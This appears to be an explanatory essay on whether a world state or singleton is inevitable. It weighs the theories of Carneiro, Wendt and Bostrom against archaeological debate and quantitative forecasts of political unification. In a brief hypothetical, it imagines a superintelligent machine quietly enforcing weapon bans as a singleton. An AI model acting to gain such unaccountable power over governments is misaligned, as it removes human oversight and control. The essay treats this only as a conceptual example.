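# Is a world state or singleton historically inevitable?

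## What it means to call a world state or singleton inevitable

A world state is a single political authority over all of humanity. The term "singleton" is broader and covers any world order in which one agency makes the decisions at the highest level, whether that agency is a government, a dictator or a machine. Neither exists today. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006), the ideal of uniting humanity politically goes back to ancient Chinese, Indian and Graeco-Roman thought. It revived after the Second World War, when Albert Einstein and other public figures called for a world state because they believed nothing else could prevent a third world war fought with atomic weapons (*The Resurgent Idea of World Government*, 2008).

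Most writers on a world state debate whether humanity should create one. A few argue that one will come, because forces at work for thousands of years are pushing toward it. Three of these writers come from different disciplines and cite different forces.

In a 2005 lecture, *From Autonomous Villages to the State*, the anthropologist Robert Carneiro argued that the number of independent political groups has fallen from roughly half a million in about 1500 BC to 193, and that the end of this trend would be the political unification of the world. He attributed the trend to war. When deserts, mountains, sea or crowded neighbours stop a defeated village from moving away, a condition he called circumscription, the victor absorbs it. The resulting larger groups then fight and absorb each other.

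In *Why a World State is Inevitable* (2003), the international relations scholar Alexander Wendt argues that individuals and groups want recognition, meaning acceptance by others as subjects with rightful standing. In his view, states with no authority above them can fight for recognition, and the weapons they develop for these fights make war increasingly hard to bear. Wendt argues that these pressures carry the world through five stages, ending in a world state. He calls his explanation teleological, meaning that it explains a process by the end-state towards which the process moves.

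In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom took the word from set theory, where a singleton is a set with one member. He points to the rise of ever higher levels of social organisation, from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms, city-states and nation states to today's international bodies. He adds that one agency might gain control if a technological breakthrough gave it a lead that nobody else could close, or if people came to want a singleton because it would solve problems, such as arms races, that separate powers cannot.

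### What would count as a single authority

A polity is any politically independent group, whatever its size. The Kuikuru of central Brazil, among whom Carneiro began fieldwork in 1953, lived in one self-governing village of about 145 people. A simple count of polities includes that village and the Inca empire, which had some ten million people, as one polity each.

Anarchy, in the study of international relations, means the absence of any authority above states, not disorder. States under anarchy trade, sign treaties and may live in peace for generations, but when two of them quarrel, no court can compel them to accept its verdict. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), the German philosopher Immanuel Kant argued that states go to war to assert what they take to be their rights because no judge exists who could say which side is in the wrong.

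Wendt defines a state, following the sociologist Max Weber, as an organisation with a monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence within a society. A world state would hold that monopoly worldwide. For one to exist, states would have to stop seeing each other as physical threats, treat an attack on one as an attack on all, and accept a common procedure whose decisions about the use of force bind them. Members of an alliance, by contrast, keep the right to refuse such decisions. A gang that rules by force alone is not a state on this definition, however large its territory, because its use of violence is not legitimate.

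The structure could otherwise be loose. Wendt allows for national armies that handle enforcement on behalf of the whole, local control of culture and the economy, and decisions made by broad deliberation without a single leader. He thinks a completed European Union, extended to the globe, would qualify as a world state.

Bostrom defines a singleton by its abilities and says nothing about legitimacy. A singleton can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

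Suppose every state signs a treaty creating a world federation. Each keeps its language, its laws and even its army, but a common council decides when anyone may use force, and the members must carry out its decisions. If people regard the council's authority as rightful, and no member may withdraw and rearm, this is a world state in Wendt's sense. It is probably also a singleton, since Bostrom counts world government, such as a democratic world republic, as one type of singleton. A federation with authority only over war would be a borderline case, because it could not tax or redraw borders. If there were independent space colonies within reach of Earth, even a strong federation would not be a singleton, because it would have rivals.

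Suppose that, without anyone signing an agreement, a superintelligent machine comes to enforce a ban on building certain weapons or a rival machine, and leaves everything else alone. Bostrom counts such a machine as a singleton even if people hardly notice it, since the test is what it could do, however rarely it acts. It would not be a world state, because governments would still command their own armies and might still fight each other with the permitted weapons, and nobody need have accepted the machine's rule as rightful.

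The difference affects what counts as evidence. The history of villages, kingdoms and empires is directly relevant to whether governments will merge into one, but much less relevant to whether a machine could gain power over all of them, because no polity in that history formed that way.

### Four claims in one word

People who call a world state inevitable often conflate four claims: that the past shows a trend towards fewer and larger polities, that this trend will continue, that a single authority will eventually form, and that it will form by a certain date. Evidence for one claim is not necessarily evidence for the next.

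Carneiro, Bostrom and Wendt all assert the past trend. Carneiro counts polities, and Bostrom lists levels of organisation. Wendt cites an earlier estimate of Carneiro's as "prima facie evidence" of some developmental process, but grants that states are hard to count three thousand years back and that their number rose in the twentieth century. A past trend on its own does not support a forecast. Children stop growing at about eighteen, but someone with measurements only up to age ten could not tell from them when the growth would end.

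Carneiro depends most on the claim that the trend will continue. He calls the trend irresistible in the title of his lecture and in an interview printed with it. But the number of polities could keep falling for centuries and then settle at five or six, if each survivor were strong enough to hold off the others. Carneiro is less sure that the trend will reach political unification, which he names as its end, than that it will continue. He asks how unification will come about, "if it is" to come about at all, and in the interview he says "if it happens".

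Wendt makes the strongest claim that one authority will form, and he bases it on a proposed mechanism rather than on extrapolation. He objects to liberal theories of progress because they project past regularities forward on the assumption that conditions will hold, which nobody can guarantee. Because he relies on a mechanism, he can accept long interruptions, and even an increase in the number of states, as steps on the way. A century of setbacks would therefore weaken his claim less than Carneiro's, but his claim depends almost entirely on whether the mechanism works as he describes.

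Bostrom is far more cautious. His "singleton hypothesis" is that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. He calls this an open question but thinks it is "more likely true than not". Taken literally, that commits him to a probability above one half, so someone who puts the chance at 55 per cent agrees with him and still thinks a permanently divided world is almost as likely.

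None of the three argues for a particular date. Carneiro speaks of hundreds of years, maybe thousands, and Bostrom gives no figure. Wendt guesses "100–200(?) years" (the question mark is his) and adds that his argument doesn't depend on the guess. That is true of his theory, but his policy advice depends somewhat on timing. He recommends that states accept international law now and get the best terms they can in the emerging order, provided the world state is not too far off to matter for policy.

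Because the forecast has no date, no amount of waiting can prove it wrong. Wendt acknowledges that the theory is hard to test. Biologists can check a theory of growth by watching many organisms mature, but the world has not reached its supposed end-state. He proposes three kinds of indirect evidence: the record of political consolidation so far, the histories of how existing states formed, and computer simulations of competing states. He concedes that none would be decisive.

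### Prediction, need and value

Whether a world state will form, whether humanity needs one, and whether one would be good are separate questions. The theorists Reinhold Niebuhr and Hans Morgenthau concluded around 1960 that nuclear weapons had made a world state logically necessary. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* reports that neither man could explain how it might come about, since the two superpowers were bound to disagree over it. The political theorist Daniel Deudney, on whose work Wendt draws, also thinks that war has become too dangerous for the present system, but he thinks states may choose to live with the danger, even though this will sooner or later end in nuclear war.

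Thomas Hobbes denied in 1651 that governments need a common superior. He argued that individuals without a government live in misery and so have good reason to submit to one. Governments without a common superior still protect their subjects' livelihoods, so they have much less reason to submit to a world state.

The need for something can help bring it about, but only if people see that need and act on it. Bostrom suggests that if only a singleton can solve certain problems, and those problems become more prominent, support for one could gradually grow. He adds that a catastrophic war could speed this up, and notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars.

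Someone can believe that a singleton is coming and still think it would be bad. Wendt describes his theory as explanatory, not normative. He thinks a world state would be desirable, but he says so in one paragraph near the end, and his argument doesn't depend on it. Bostrom writes that singletons could be good, bad or neutral. When a single country adopts a ruinous system, others can overtake it, take in its emigrants or serve as a model for its reformers. His main worry is that a bad singleton would leave no others to do this.

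People have also judged a political union rational without expecting it to happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who in 1756 judged a plan for a federation of European princes perfectly rational but did not expect the princes to agree to it. He thought that only a revolution could establish such a federation, and that the revolution might do more harm at once than the federation would prevent for ages.

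### Kant and Hegel expected many states

Wendt takes the idea that conflict drives political development from two German philosophers, neither of whom expected it to merge the world's states into one. In *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784), Kant argued that the suffering of repeated wars would bring states to join a federation in which even the smallest could rely on a united power for its security. He called this the inevitable outcome of history. Eleven years later he proposed a weaker league of free states that join voluntarily and keep their sovereignty. He wrote that reason demands a world republic but that states do not want one. He also feared that a single power ruling over all nations would become a soulless despotism and then collapse into anarchy, in the sense of disorder.

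Scholars dispute how far Kant had retreated. Pauline Kleingeld, in *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (2004), argues that most readers have mistaken the league for his final aim. On her reading, his ideal remained a federation with the power to enforce its laws, and he recommended the voluntary league as a first step because forcing unwilling states into a union would violate the self-government of their peoples. She adds that he never advocates dissolving the existing states into one. If she is right, Kant's view is closer to Wendt's than Wendt suggests. Wendt writes that Kant's end-state leaves anarchy in place, which is true of the league but not of a federation that can enforce its laws. Wendt's own world state would also keep the old states as its parts.

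The gap between Wendt and Hegel is wider. In the *Philosophy of Right*, G. W. F. Hegel described independence as a people's most fundamental freedom and highest dignity. He dismissed Kant's league because he saw a state as an individual, and individuals define themselves against something else, so even a family of states would have to create an enemy. Tal Meir Giladi explains in *Hegel on International Recognition* that Hegel thought persons need other persons to develop as free subjects, whereas states are complete in themselves. On this view, no judge can therefore stand above states, and each state decides at its own discretion whether to recognise another.

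Hegel argued that the struggle for recognition binds individuals into a state, but he held that it does not bind states together in the same way, because states are self-sufficient. Wendt extends Hegel's account to relations between states, arguing that military technology has ended their self-sufficiency. Nuclear missiles, which did not exist when Kant and Hegel wrote, can destroy a state in one blow, and Wendt argues that states exposed to such weapons can no longer protect their members on their own.

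## Carneiro's argument that conquest reduces the number of polities

Carneiro's argument starts from a contrast between the Amazon basin and the coast of Peru. Villages in both places farmed and fought their neighbours, but the coastal villages merged into states while most Amazonian ones stayed independent. Carneiro told an audience in 2005 that the manioc gardens of the Kuikuru of Brazil were more productive than Inca farming, yet the Kuikuru had no government above the village. This contradicted the common assumption among archaeologists, when he first went to Brazil, that farming was enough to produce a state. They thought that surplus food freed some people to become potters, metalworkers and priests, and that a government somehow followed.

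### Why villages merged in Peru and not in Amazonia

Carneiro, in *A Theory of the Origin of the State* (1970), attributed the difference to the availability of land. Amazonia had plenty of forest suitable for gardens, and even in the more crowded areas villages were at least 10 or 15 miles apart. Villages fought to avenge killings, capture women or gain prestige, but rarely for land. A defeated village could move to another part of the forest and farm about as well as before, and many did so to escape further attacks. War therefore scattered the villages and kept them independent.

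Peru's coastal villages lay in short river valleys with the sea at one end, mountains at the other and desert on both sides. While land was still plentiful, they grew, split and fought much as the Amazonian villages did. They kept splitting until people were farming all the land that was easy to use. By then villages were probably fighting over land itself. People worked their fields harder and added new ones with terraces and irrigation, but the demand for land grew faster than the supply, and the wars became more frequent and more intense. The losers now had nowhere to go. If the victors neither killed nor expelled them, they could stay only by paying tribute in food, and sometimes by giving up their independence altogether.

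Carneiro thought that every independent village could grow more food than it did, but produced a surplus only when a conqueror forced it to. The surplus, taken as tribute, fed warriors, officials and priests. Several villages under one permanent paramount chief made a chiefdom, and chiefdoms then fought each other until the strongest held a whole valley. Its best warriors became administrators who collected taxes, raised labour and kept order, and Carneiro called the result a state. Kingdoms covering several valleys followed, and the Incas eventually conquered them all. Carneiro described his reconstruction of the early stages as "admittedly inferential", though consistent with the archaeology.

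Carneiro defines a state as an independent unit of many communities whose central government can tax, draft people for work or war, and enforce laws. He rejected Weber's definition, which Wendt uses and which requires a monopoly on legitimate violence, because several Anglo-Saxon kingdoms allowed individuals to take the law into their own hands for certain offences. A world state in Carneiro's sense would therefore need the power to tax and draft people, which Wendt does not require, but would not need a monopoly on legitimate violence.

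The theory fitted the valleys of the Nile and the Indus, Mesopotamia and the Valley of Mexico, where deserts or mountains enclosed the farmland. It did not fit the Maya and the Olmec of Mexico and Guatemala, who built large polities in open country. Carneiro therefore added two conditions. Rich fishing grounds or unusually fertile soil can draw people into one area (resource concentration), and once the area is full, a village's neighbours block its escape much as a desert would (social circumscription). In *The Circumscription Theory* (2012), Carneiro compared an enclosed valley to a pressure cooker, in which water boils faster than in an open pot. States took longer to form where only neighbours blocked escape, because some villages near the edge got away.

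### From river valleys to the whole world

Carneiro's 1978 essay *Political Expansion as an Expression of the Principle of Competitive Exclusion* (available in *The Concise Evolutionary Essays*) extended the argument to the whole world. Under this principle from ecology, two species that live in the same place and depend on the same limited resource cannot both persist, because the one that uses the resource slightly better eventually displaces the other. Among polities, the resource is land and the main advantage is size. Once one chiefdom formed, it would beat the smaller villages around it in war, so they had to form chiefdoms of their own or lose their independence.

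Carneiro trained with the anthropologist Leslie White, whose followers looked for general laws of cultural evolution. In his introduction to *The Concise Evolutionary Essays*, Graber quotes one such law from 1960: a culture that exploits the energy in its environment more effectively tends to spread at the expense of others. Carneiro's political example was the southeastern United States. By the time the Spaniards arrived in the sixteenth century, small chiefdoms there had absorbed the independent villages, and larger chiefdoms had then absorbed nearly all the small ones.

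This reasoning can also apply outside river valleys. States now claim almost all habitable land, so the people of a defeated state cannot move elsewhere, as Amazonian villagers could. If defeated groups are absorbed because they have nowhere to go, that condition now holds worldwide.

The ecological principle supports a single world polity less strongly than it seems to, because species can coexist indefinitely if they use different resources or live in different places. It predicts one winner for each way of life in each place, and ecologists do not conclude from it that one species will take over the Earth. To predict a single polity, Carneiro has to assume that all polities compete for the same resources in the same place. This was roughly true of the villages in one Peruvian valley, but it is much less obviously true of distant states such as Switzerland and Indonesia.

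Conquered peoples also differ from displaced species in that they can regain their independence. Conquest therefore lowers the number of polities only if the winner can govern what it has taken. The chiefdom of Coosa, in what is now northern Georgia, left the chiefs it defeated in office because that was convenient. By about 1560 one of them had stopped paying tribute, and Coosa asked visiting Spaniards to help force him back under its control. Powhatan, who ruled 163 villages in Virginia half a century later, replaced subordinate chiefs with his own brothers and sons, whom he could trust more. Carneiro saw this change as the step that made large chiefdoms stable. He made a similar point about the Iraq War when he said that pacifying a country is quite different from invading it.

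### The count and the projected date

In 1978 Carneiro estimated that the world had fewer than 200,000 independent polities around 9000 BC, and that the number peaked at about 600,000 around 1000 BC. In a 2005 lecture he put the peak at half a million, around 1500 BC. Most early polities were bands and villages that left no written records, so the prehistoric figures are informed guesses.

On the 1978 figures, the number of polities rose for about eight thousand years and has fallen for only three thousand. Carneiro dates the first groups of villages under one ruler to around 5000 BC, so the number kept rising for some four thousand years after conquest had begun. During that time, villages grew and split faster than chiefs and kings could absorb them. The number of polities depends on both merging and splitting, so forecasting it requires forecasting both.

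Chase-Dunn (1990), in *World State Formation*, reports that Carneiro extrapolated from the growth in the size of polities and the fall in their number over the previous two thousand years. Carneiro concluded that a world state would almost certainly form within the next thousand years, most probably by about AD 2300. Chase-Dunn adds that this assumes humanity does not destroy itself in a nuclear war first. Carneiro returned to the question in *The Political Unification of the World* (2004), which he subtitled "some speculations", and in the 2005 interview he gave a looser estimate of hundreds or perhaps thousands of years.

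A calculation of our own, not taken from any of the authors discussed, illustrates how much the date depends on the method. Suppose the number of polities fell by the same percentage every year, from 600,000 in 1000 BC to 193 in AD 2005. The number after *t* years is then 600,000 × e^(−*rt*), where *r* is the yearly rate of decline. The two dates are 3,004 years apart, so *r* = ln(600,000 ÷ 193) ÷ 3,004, or about 0.27 per cent a year, and the number halves every 259 years. At the same rate, going from 193 to one would take a further ln(193) ÷ *r* years, or about 1,970, so the world would reach a single polity near AD 4000.

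To reach a single polity by 2300, the number would have to fall by about 1.8 per cent a year from 2005, nearly seven times as fast as its past average. It cannot have fallen that fast throughout the past, because the world would then have had 600,000 polities as recently as about 1550. Carneiro's date therefore requires the decline to speed up. He had a theoretical reason to expect this, since he believed that once villages began to combine, the process went faster and faster. In the twentieth century, though, the number of states rose.

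The table gives the year in which one polity would be left under different assumptions, all ending with 193 in 2005.

| Starting number | Pattern of decline | Year with one polity |
|---|---|---|
| 600,000 in 1000 BC | same percentage each year | about 3970 |
| 500,000 in 1500 BC | same percentage each year | about 4350 |
| 100,000 in 1000 BC | same percentage each year | about 4530 |
| 2 million in 1000 BC | same percentage each year | about 3710 |
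| 600,000 in 1000 BC | same number each year | 2006 |

The predicted date depends less on the estimate of how many polities existed in prehistory than on how their number is assumed to decline. A twentyfold difference in the guess for 1000 BC moves the date by about eight hundred years. Assuming that the number of polities falls by a constant amount rather than a constant percentage moves it by almost two thousand years and gives a date that has already passed. Better archaeology would improve the starting number, but it would not show how the last two hundred polities will behave. Researchers who used other measures have arrived at later dates than Carneiro's. Peregrine, Ember and Ember (2004), in *Predicting the Future State of the World Using Archaeological Data*, expect a world state by AD 5000, while Taagepera and Nemčok (2024), in *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is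 Ahead*, get about 3700 from the areas of states and 5000 from their populations.

Chase-Dunn accepts the broad trend but objects to drawing it as a smooth curve. Empires grew, fell apart and grew again, and the largest increases in size came in sudden jumps. The end of the European colonial empires then made the average sovereign state smaller. An extrapolation from such an uneven trend depends heavily on whether it starts just after a jump or during a long period of little change.

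### Villages and states in the same count

Carneiro's count gives every polity the same weight, so a merger of India and China would lower it by one, as would the absorption of a Kuikuru village. Since most polities in 1000 BC were villages, the fall from 600,000 to 193 came mostly from villages losing their independence to larger neighbours. Very little of it came from large states merging with each other, which would have to happen for the count to fall from 193 to one.

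The archaeologist Stephen Kowalewski raised a more basic objection, that no village was truly independent because each belonged to a wider network. In *Answers to Critiques* (2012), Carneiro replied from his experience of the Kuikuru, who traded with other villages, married into them and joined their ceremonies, but made political decisions without consulting anyone outside. This answers Kowalewski well, because it shows that a village can be as independent as a state and so belongs in a count of independent units. It does not establish whether villages and states lose their independence for the same reasons.

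### The 2012 debate over war and population

Kowalewski was one of twenty-two commentators on the theory in a 2012 issue of the journal *Social Evolution & History*. Carneiro had opened the exchange with a restatement that changed the theory in two ways. He now held that war is essential to the formation of states, while enclosed land speeds it up but is not essential. He had also once thought that most of the first chiefdoms formed when the strongest village conquered its neighbours one by one. He now thought it likelier that several villages formed an alliance under a temporary war leader, whom he called a pendragon after the Welsh title. If wars were frequent enough, the leader's loyal warriors helped him keep his powers in peacetime, and the alliance became a chiefdom. Carneiro cited sixteenth-century societies in northern Venezuela and Guyana as examples, but called the new account tentative.

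Grinin and Korotayev reviewed the exchange in *Emergence of Chiefdoms and States* (2012) and found a very wide range of opinion. The objection Carneiro took most seriously concerned population. In his original theory, population growth made land scarce, and this scarcity turned raids into wars of conquest. Peter Peregrine replied in *Population Pressure Problems* (2012) that tests of this idea had found no support for it, and that the population appears to have fallen just before states arose in the Valley of Oaxaca in Mexico and in lower Mesopotamia.

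Carneiro answered with newer work on Oaxaca by the archaeologists Elsa Redmond and Charles Spencer. Between 300 and 100 BC, the hilltop town of Monte Albán grew from the centre of a chiefdom into the capital of a state, and its estimated population tripled to more than 17,000. Its armies burned rival towns and killed their people, so the valley's total population could have fallen while the new state's grew. This is plausible, but Carneiro offers it as a scenario and does not show that losses elsewhere in the valley exceeded Monte Albán's growth. He also pointed out that a population in decline must once have been larger, perhaps large enough to have produced a chiefdom already.

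Turchin and Korotayev (2006) offer a different defence in *Population Dynamics and Internal Warfare*. Studies had found no positive correlation between population density and warfare. Turchin and Korotayev argue that this is to be expected if each affects the other with a delay. Crowding leads to war, war reduces the population, and the fighting may continue for a while after the crowding has gone. A study that measures both at a single time could therefore find few people and many wars in a society, even though crowding had started the wars. If they are right, a shrinking population at the time a state formed would not rule out population pressure as the cause.

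Carneiro eventually conceded that wars of conquest can begin before population pressure appears, and even without it. Joyce Marcus, in *The Formation of Political Hierarchies and the Loss of Autonomy* (2012), had proposed replacing population pressure with "competitive interaction", a looser term that covers rivalry between chiefs. Carneiro thought the concession harmless, because war remained the means by which small polities became large ones. But it makes the theory less useful for forecasting. Population pressure explained why people who had long fought for revenge began to fight for territory. Without it, the theory needs another reason for rulers to keep wanting their neighbours' land, and ambition or rivalry is much harder to project a thousand years ahead than population growth.

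Other commentators questioned whether war was as common as Carneiro believed. Herbert Barry, in *Political Integration without Warfare* (2012), used scores for the frequency of war that Carol and Melvin Ember had published for a world sample of 186 societies. The sample includes 105 societies that no outside power had yet pacified and that have a score for external war. Barry took these scores as evidence against the assumption that independent communities fight constantly. Carneiro replied that the other 81 must have fought before somebody pacified them, so the data supported him. But some of the 81 may have been left out because they lack a score, and even if all of them had fought at some time, that would support only the claim that war is nearly universal, which Barry's figures did not contradict.

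Caral, on the Peruvian coast itself, is a harder case for Carneiro's theory. It was a chiefdom with monumental buildings about four thousand years ago, and the archaeologist Jonathan Haas, who worked there, found no trace of war. Carneiro suggested that the evidence might have eroded or be buried under the sand, or that the inhabitants might have removed their fortifications after uniting the valley. He admitted that a single genuine exception would damage a theory that claims to cover every case, and allowed his critics to count Caral against him until he could prove otherwise. He similarly attributed the lack of evidence for war at Stonehenge to a peace that earlier wars had made possible. These explanations may be correct, but if a lack of evidence for war can always mean that a victor had already imposed peace, it is hard to say what archaeological evidence could refute the theory.

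Carneiro's claim about enclosed land has held up less well than his claim about war. Nomads built states on the open steppes of central Asia, and Carneiro admitted that he had avoided the region for that reason. In the Apa Tani valley in northeastern India, mountains surround a dense population, including one village of about 7,000 people, but the villages never united. Carneiro replied that enclosure makes a chiefdom more likely but does not guarantee one. A later article, *Early State Formation*, rejects the whole theory and disputes one of its standard examples, the Basin of Mexico. It argues that mountains would not have stopped people there from leaving, because they already travelled everywhere on foot.

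A broad claim about coercion survives the debate. Carneiro maintained that no polity, from a hamlet to an empire, ever gave up its independence willingly, and he challenged his critics to name one that had. He counted threats as force. The Incas, for example, preferred to persuade a neighbouring ruler before attacking, but the ruler knew that their army was waiting. Counting threats makes the claim more plausible but also harder to disprove, since almost any union of a weak polity with a strong one involves some fear.

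### Break-up and long standstills

The philosopher Nikolai Rozov challenged Carneiro on the collapse of large polities, which his theory leaves out. Carneiro agreed that chiefdoms and states broke up "at least as often" as they consolidated, and said that he had left the subject to others. The number of polities can still fall under these conditions. If a conqueror unites ten villages into a kingdom that later splits into three, one merger and one collapse have reduced the number of polities by seven. But the pace of the decline then depends on how often large polities collapse and into how many pieces, which Carneiro's theory does not address.

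Carneiro also knew of places where the process stopped. When the Spaniards reached the Cauca Valley in Colombia around 1530, it held some eighty chiefdoms, and archaeology suggests that chiefdoms had existed there for about a thousand years. They fought often, but mainly for revenge. In ancient Greece, mountains made it easy to unite a single valley but hard to conquer the next, and Carneiro describes centuries in which the city-states made alliances to keep a balance of power. Neighbours fought frequently in both places, but war alone did not bring either under a single ruler.

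### From the first states to the last

Carneiro thought that the hard step was the first one, from independent villages to larger units. In 1970 he wrote that this step was a change in kind, and that everything afterwards was "only a change in degree". If he was right, the merger of the last few states would be the same kind of event as the many mergers before it, and evidence from Peru would bear directly on it.

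Chase-Dunn disagrees, arguing that a general principle of competitive exclusion hides differences in how different systems centralise and break up. Kinship held villages and chiefdoms together, rulers of the early empires extracted tribute by force, and the modern world economy runs on markets. Trade now joins the whole world in one economic network, yet the world is still politically divided. The ruler of a tributary empire usually had to conquer a region to get its wealth, whereas a modern state can often buy what it wants from a country it does not govern.

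The closest historical parallels to a world state are what the political scientist David Wilkinson calls universal empires, each of which conquered every significant rival in its civilisation. Chase-Dunn reports that Wilkinson counted about twenty-three of them, lasting around 200 years on average, and thirty-two systems of several competing states. The fifteen such systems whose duration he could estimate lasted about 380 years on average. The longest is the present one, which he dates from AD 235, when in his view the Roman universal empire ended. Civilisations have moved back and forth between the two forms. Chase-Dunn thinks Wilkinson classed some intermediate cases, such as two large empires facing each other, as systems of many states, which would make those systems look more common and longer-lived than they were. Conquest did repeatedly bring whole regions under a single ruler, which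 supports Carneiro. Even allowing for Chase-Dunn's objection, though, such rule seldom lasted, which is a problem for an argument that ends with one polity.

Carneiro is also unclear about how the final merger would happen. At the end of the 2005 lecture he named two possibilities, conquest or a voluntary surrender of sovereignty "in some higher interest", and did not choose between them. But in the interview he said societies never give up sovereignty voluntarily. If that rule has no exceptions, only force or the threat of it could produce a world state.

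Graber (2015), in *Is Political Evolution Over*, tested Carneiro's theory against the twentieth century, when population grew and there was a great deal of war. The theory implies that states should have become much larger, but the average population of nations grew only modestly by Graber's measure of political evolution. One reading is that population pressure and war are necessary for political growth but not sufficient, and that when growth resumes it will again come by force. The other is that growth took a new form, in which fear of another world war led states to give up some independence to the League of Nations and then the United Nations. Graber found that population density accounted for about three quarters of the variation in this kind of federation. However, the analysis had only eleven data points, one for each decade, and two quantities that both change steadily over a century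 will usually correlate whether or not one causes the other.

Carneiro would probably not have accepted the second reading. When Barry offered the United Nations as a case of peaceful union, Carneiro answered that an event a few decades old had "precious little relevance" to how chiefdoms and states arose in earlier millennia, and asked how many wars the UN had prevented. But if the behaviour of modern states is poor evidence about ancient villages, the reverse is also true, and the forecast loses most of its evidence.

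Carneiro's revised account of the first chiefdoms suggests that states could also be unified through an alliance. They could join it freely, for protection, and later find that its leader would not give up the powers they had granted for the war. They would lose their independence without having chosen to, and without the leader having to conquer each of them. For this to produce a world state, the winning alliance would have to hold together after defeating its last enemy, when its members would least need a leader.

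## Forecasts of a single world state from the sizes of polities

Carneiro forecast a world state from the number of polities, but most other forecasters have used their sizes, because any count depends heavily on which small polities it includes. In *Cliopatria*, Bennett, Mutch and colleagues (2025) mapped more than 1,600 polities that existed between 3400 BC and AD 2024. Their count rises over time, whereas Carneiro's falls. They include a polity only if written sources record it and, with rare exceptions, only if it covered at least 5,000 square kilometres and lasted at least fifty years. Their maps therefore omit the hundreds of thousands of villages that Carneiro counted.

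### The effective number of polities

The political scientist Rein Taagepera (1997), in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, avoided most of this problem with a measure that gives small polities very little weight. He took it from the study of party systems, where it describes how fragmented a parliament is. If the polities of the world hold shares *s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃ and so on of its land or its people, the effective number of polities is

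*N* = 1 ÷ (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + *s*₃² + …)

Ten polities of equal size each have a share of 0.1. The squares of these shares add up to 0.1, so *N* is 10. If one polity holds everything, *N* is 1. When the sizes are unequal, *N* is the number of equal polities that would make the world just as concentrated.

Taagepera's example has four polities with 45, 29, 21 and 5 per cent of the total. The squares of their shares are 0.2025, 0.0841, 0.0441 and 0.0025, which add up to 0.3332, so *N* is 3.00. The smallest polity contributes less than 1 per cent of that sum. Very different worlds can have the same effective number. Three polities with 34, 33 and 33 per cent also give 3.00, and so do seven with 53, 17, 9, 9, 8, 3 and 1 per cent. *N* therefore does not show whether one polity dominates, as the largest does in the world of seven.

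The measure suits ancient history because historians can estimate it from the sizes of the largest polities alone. If they knew only the two largest of the seven, with 53 and 17 per cent, they could still place *N* between 2.82, its value if two equal polities shared the remaining 30 per cent, and 3.23, its value if countless tiny ones did.

By land area, the effective number was 24 in 1995. Merging India and China would have lowered it to about 22, while absorbing a Kuikuru village would not have changed it measurably. The break-up of the Soviet Union replaced one state with fifteen but raised the effective number only from 19 to 24. Almost all of that rise occurred because the largest state shrank from about 22 to 17 million square kilometres.

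### Taagepera's two trend lines

Taagepera measured the areas of large polities in historical atlases, starting from about 3000 BC. He treated each patch of colour on the map as one polity. Atlases leave much of the ancient world blank, so he assigned the blank areas to polities too small to map, some of them perhaps single families. He estimated populations by combining the territories with other scholars' estimates of how many people lived there, which adds more guesswork.

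His simplest assumption was that the effective number falls by the same percentage every year. He knew of no theoretical reason to expect the fall to speed up or slow down. The best-fitting line for land area is

*N* = 1300 × e^(−0.0019*t*)

where *t* is the year AD, with years BC as negative numbers. On this line the effective number halves about every 365 years. The fit has an r² of 0.90, which means that the line accounts for 90 per cent of the variation in the figures. The line reaches one when *t* equals ln(1300) ÷ 0.0019, or about AD 3800. The line for population is

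*N* = 31 × e^(−0.0008*t*)

with an r² of 0.68, and it reaches one near AD 4300.

These dates cannot both be right, because a state that held all the land would also hold all the people. Taagepera therefore looked for a rule that connects the two measures. Large states tend to form where people are, so he expected population to be no more fragmented than land. The effective number by population should then lie between one and the effective number by area. Having no other information, he estimated it as the geometric mean of these limits, which is the square root of the effective number by area.

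This rule is a guess made in the absence of information, not a theory of how states form, but the lines fitted separately to area and population come close to it. The square root of the area line is 36 × e^(−0.00095*t*), and the population line is 31 × e^(−0.0008*t*). When Taagepera adjusted the two lines slightly so that the rule held exactly, both reached one in the year 3982.

The figures scatter widely around the area line, and some differ from it by almost a factor of ten. The lower edge of this band reaches one around AD 2600, and Taagepera concluded that a world state is highly unlikely to appear before then, even briefly. He did not extend the upper edge, but it would reach one near AD 5000. He gave even odds of a single world polity around 3800, based on the middle of the band and not on any account of how states merge.

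### Dates from other methods

Taagepera compared his result with Carneiro's date of about 2300 and with two other forecasts. In *Imperial Cycles and World Order* (1967), the anthropologist Raoul Naroll studied past empires and estimated a 50 per cent chance of a world state by 2200. Marano's *A Macrohistoric Trend Toward World Government* (1973) extrapolated the growth of the largest empire and projected that it would cover all the land on Earth around 3500.

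Peregrine and colleagues used archaeological data instead of atlases. They took all 289 cases in the *Outline of Archaeological Traditions*, a list of past societies compiled for comparative research, and used codes for how politically integrated each one was. Integration rose over 12,000 years along a quadratic curve, which they extended to get their date of AD 5000. They thought this reasonable but warned of possible problems with method and theory, and in their subtitle they called the exercise "archaeomancy", or divination by archaeology. A quadratic curve either climbs for ever or turns back down, so it could not describe a world that united and stayed united.

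Taagepera returned to the subject with Miroslav Nemčok in *How Top States Have Become Larger* (2024). They extrapolated both the effective number and the largest state's share of the world. This share reaches 100 per cent around the year 4400 by area and around 5300 by population. Combining all these estimates gives 4600.

| Forecast | Published | What it extends | Year of a single polity |
|---|---|---|---|
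| Naroll | 1967 | record of past empires | 2200 (even odds) |
| Marano | 1973 | area of the largest empire | 3500 |
| Carneiro | 1978 | number of polities | 2300 |
| Taagepera | 1997 | effective number by area | 3800 |
| | | effective number by population | 4300 |
| | | both, with the square-root rule | 3982 |
| Peregrine and colleagues | 2004 | political integration in 289 archaeological cases | by 5000 |
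| Taagepera and Nemčok | 2024 | effective number by area | 3700 |
| | | effective number by population | 5000 |
| | | largest state's share of land | 4400 |
| | | largest state's share of people | 5300 |
| | | all four combined | 4600 |

The forecast dates span about 3,000 years, more than half the length of the record that most of them extrapolate. The forecasters agree that polities have grown on the whole, but they disagree about which measure to extrapolate and which curve to use, and the data do not settle either choice. The combined date published in 2024 is about 600 years later than the one published in 1997. Adding twenty-seven years to a record of five thousand would barely change the trend, so most of the difference must come from revised data and a different way of combining them.

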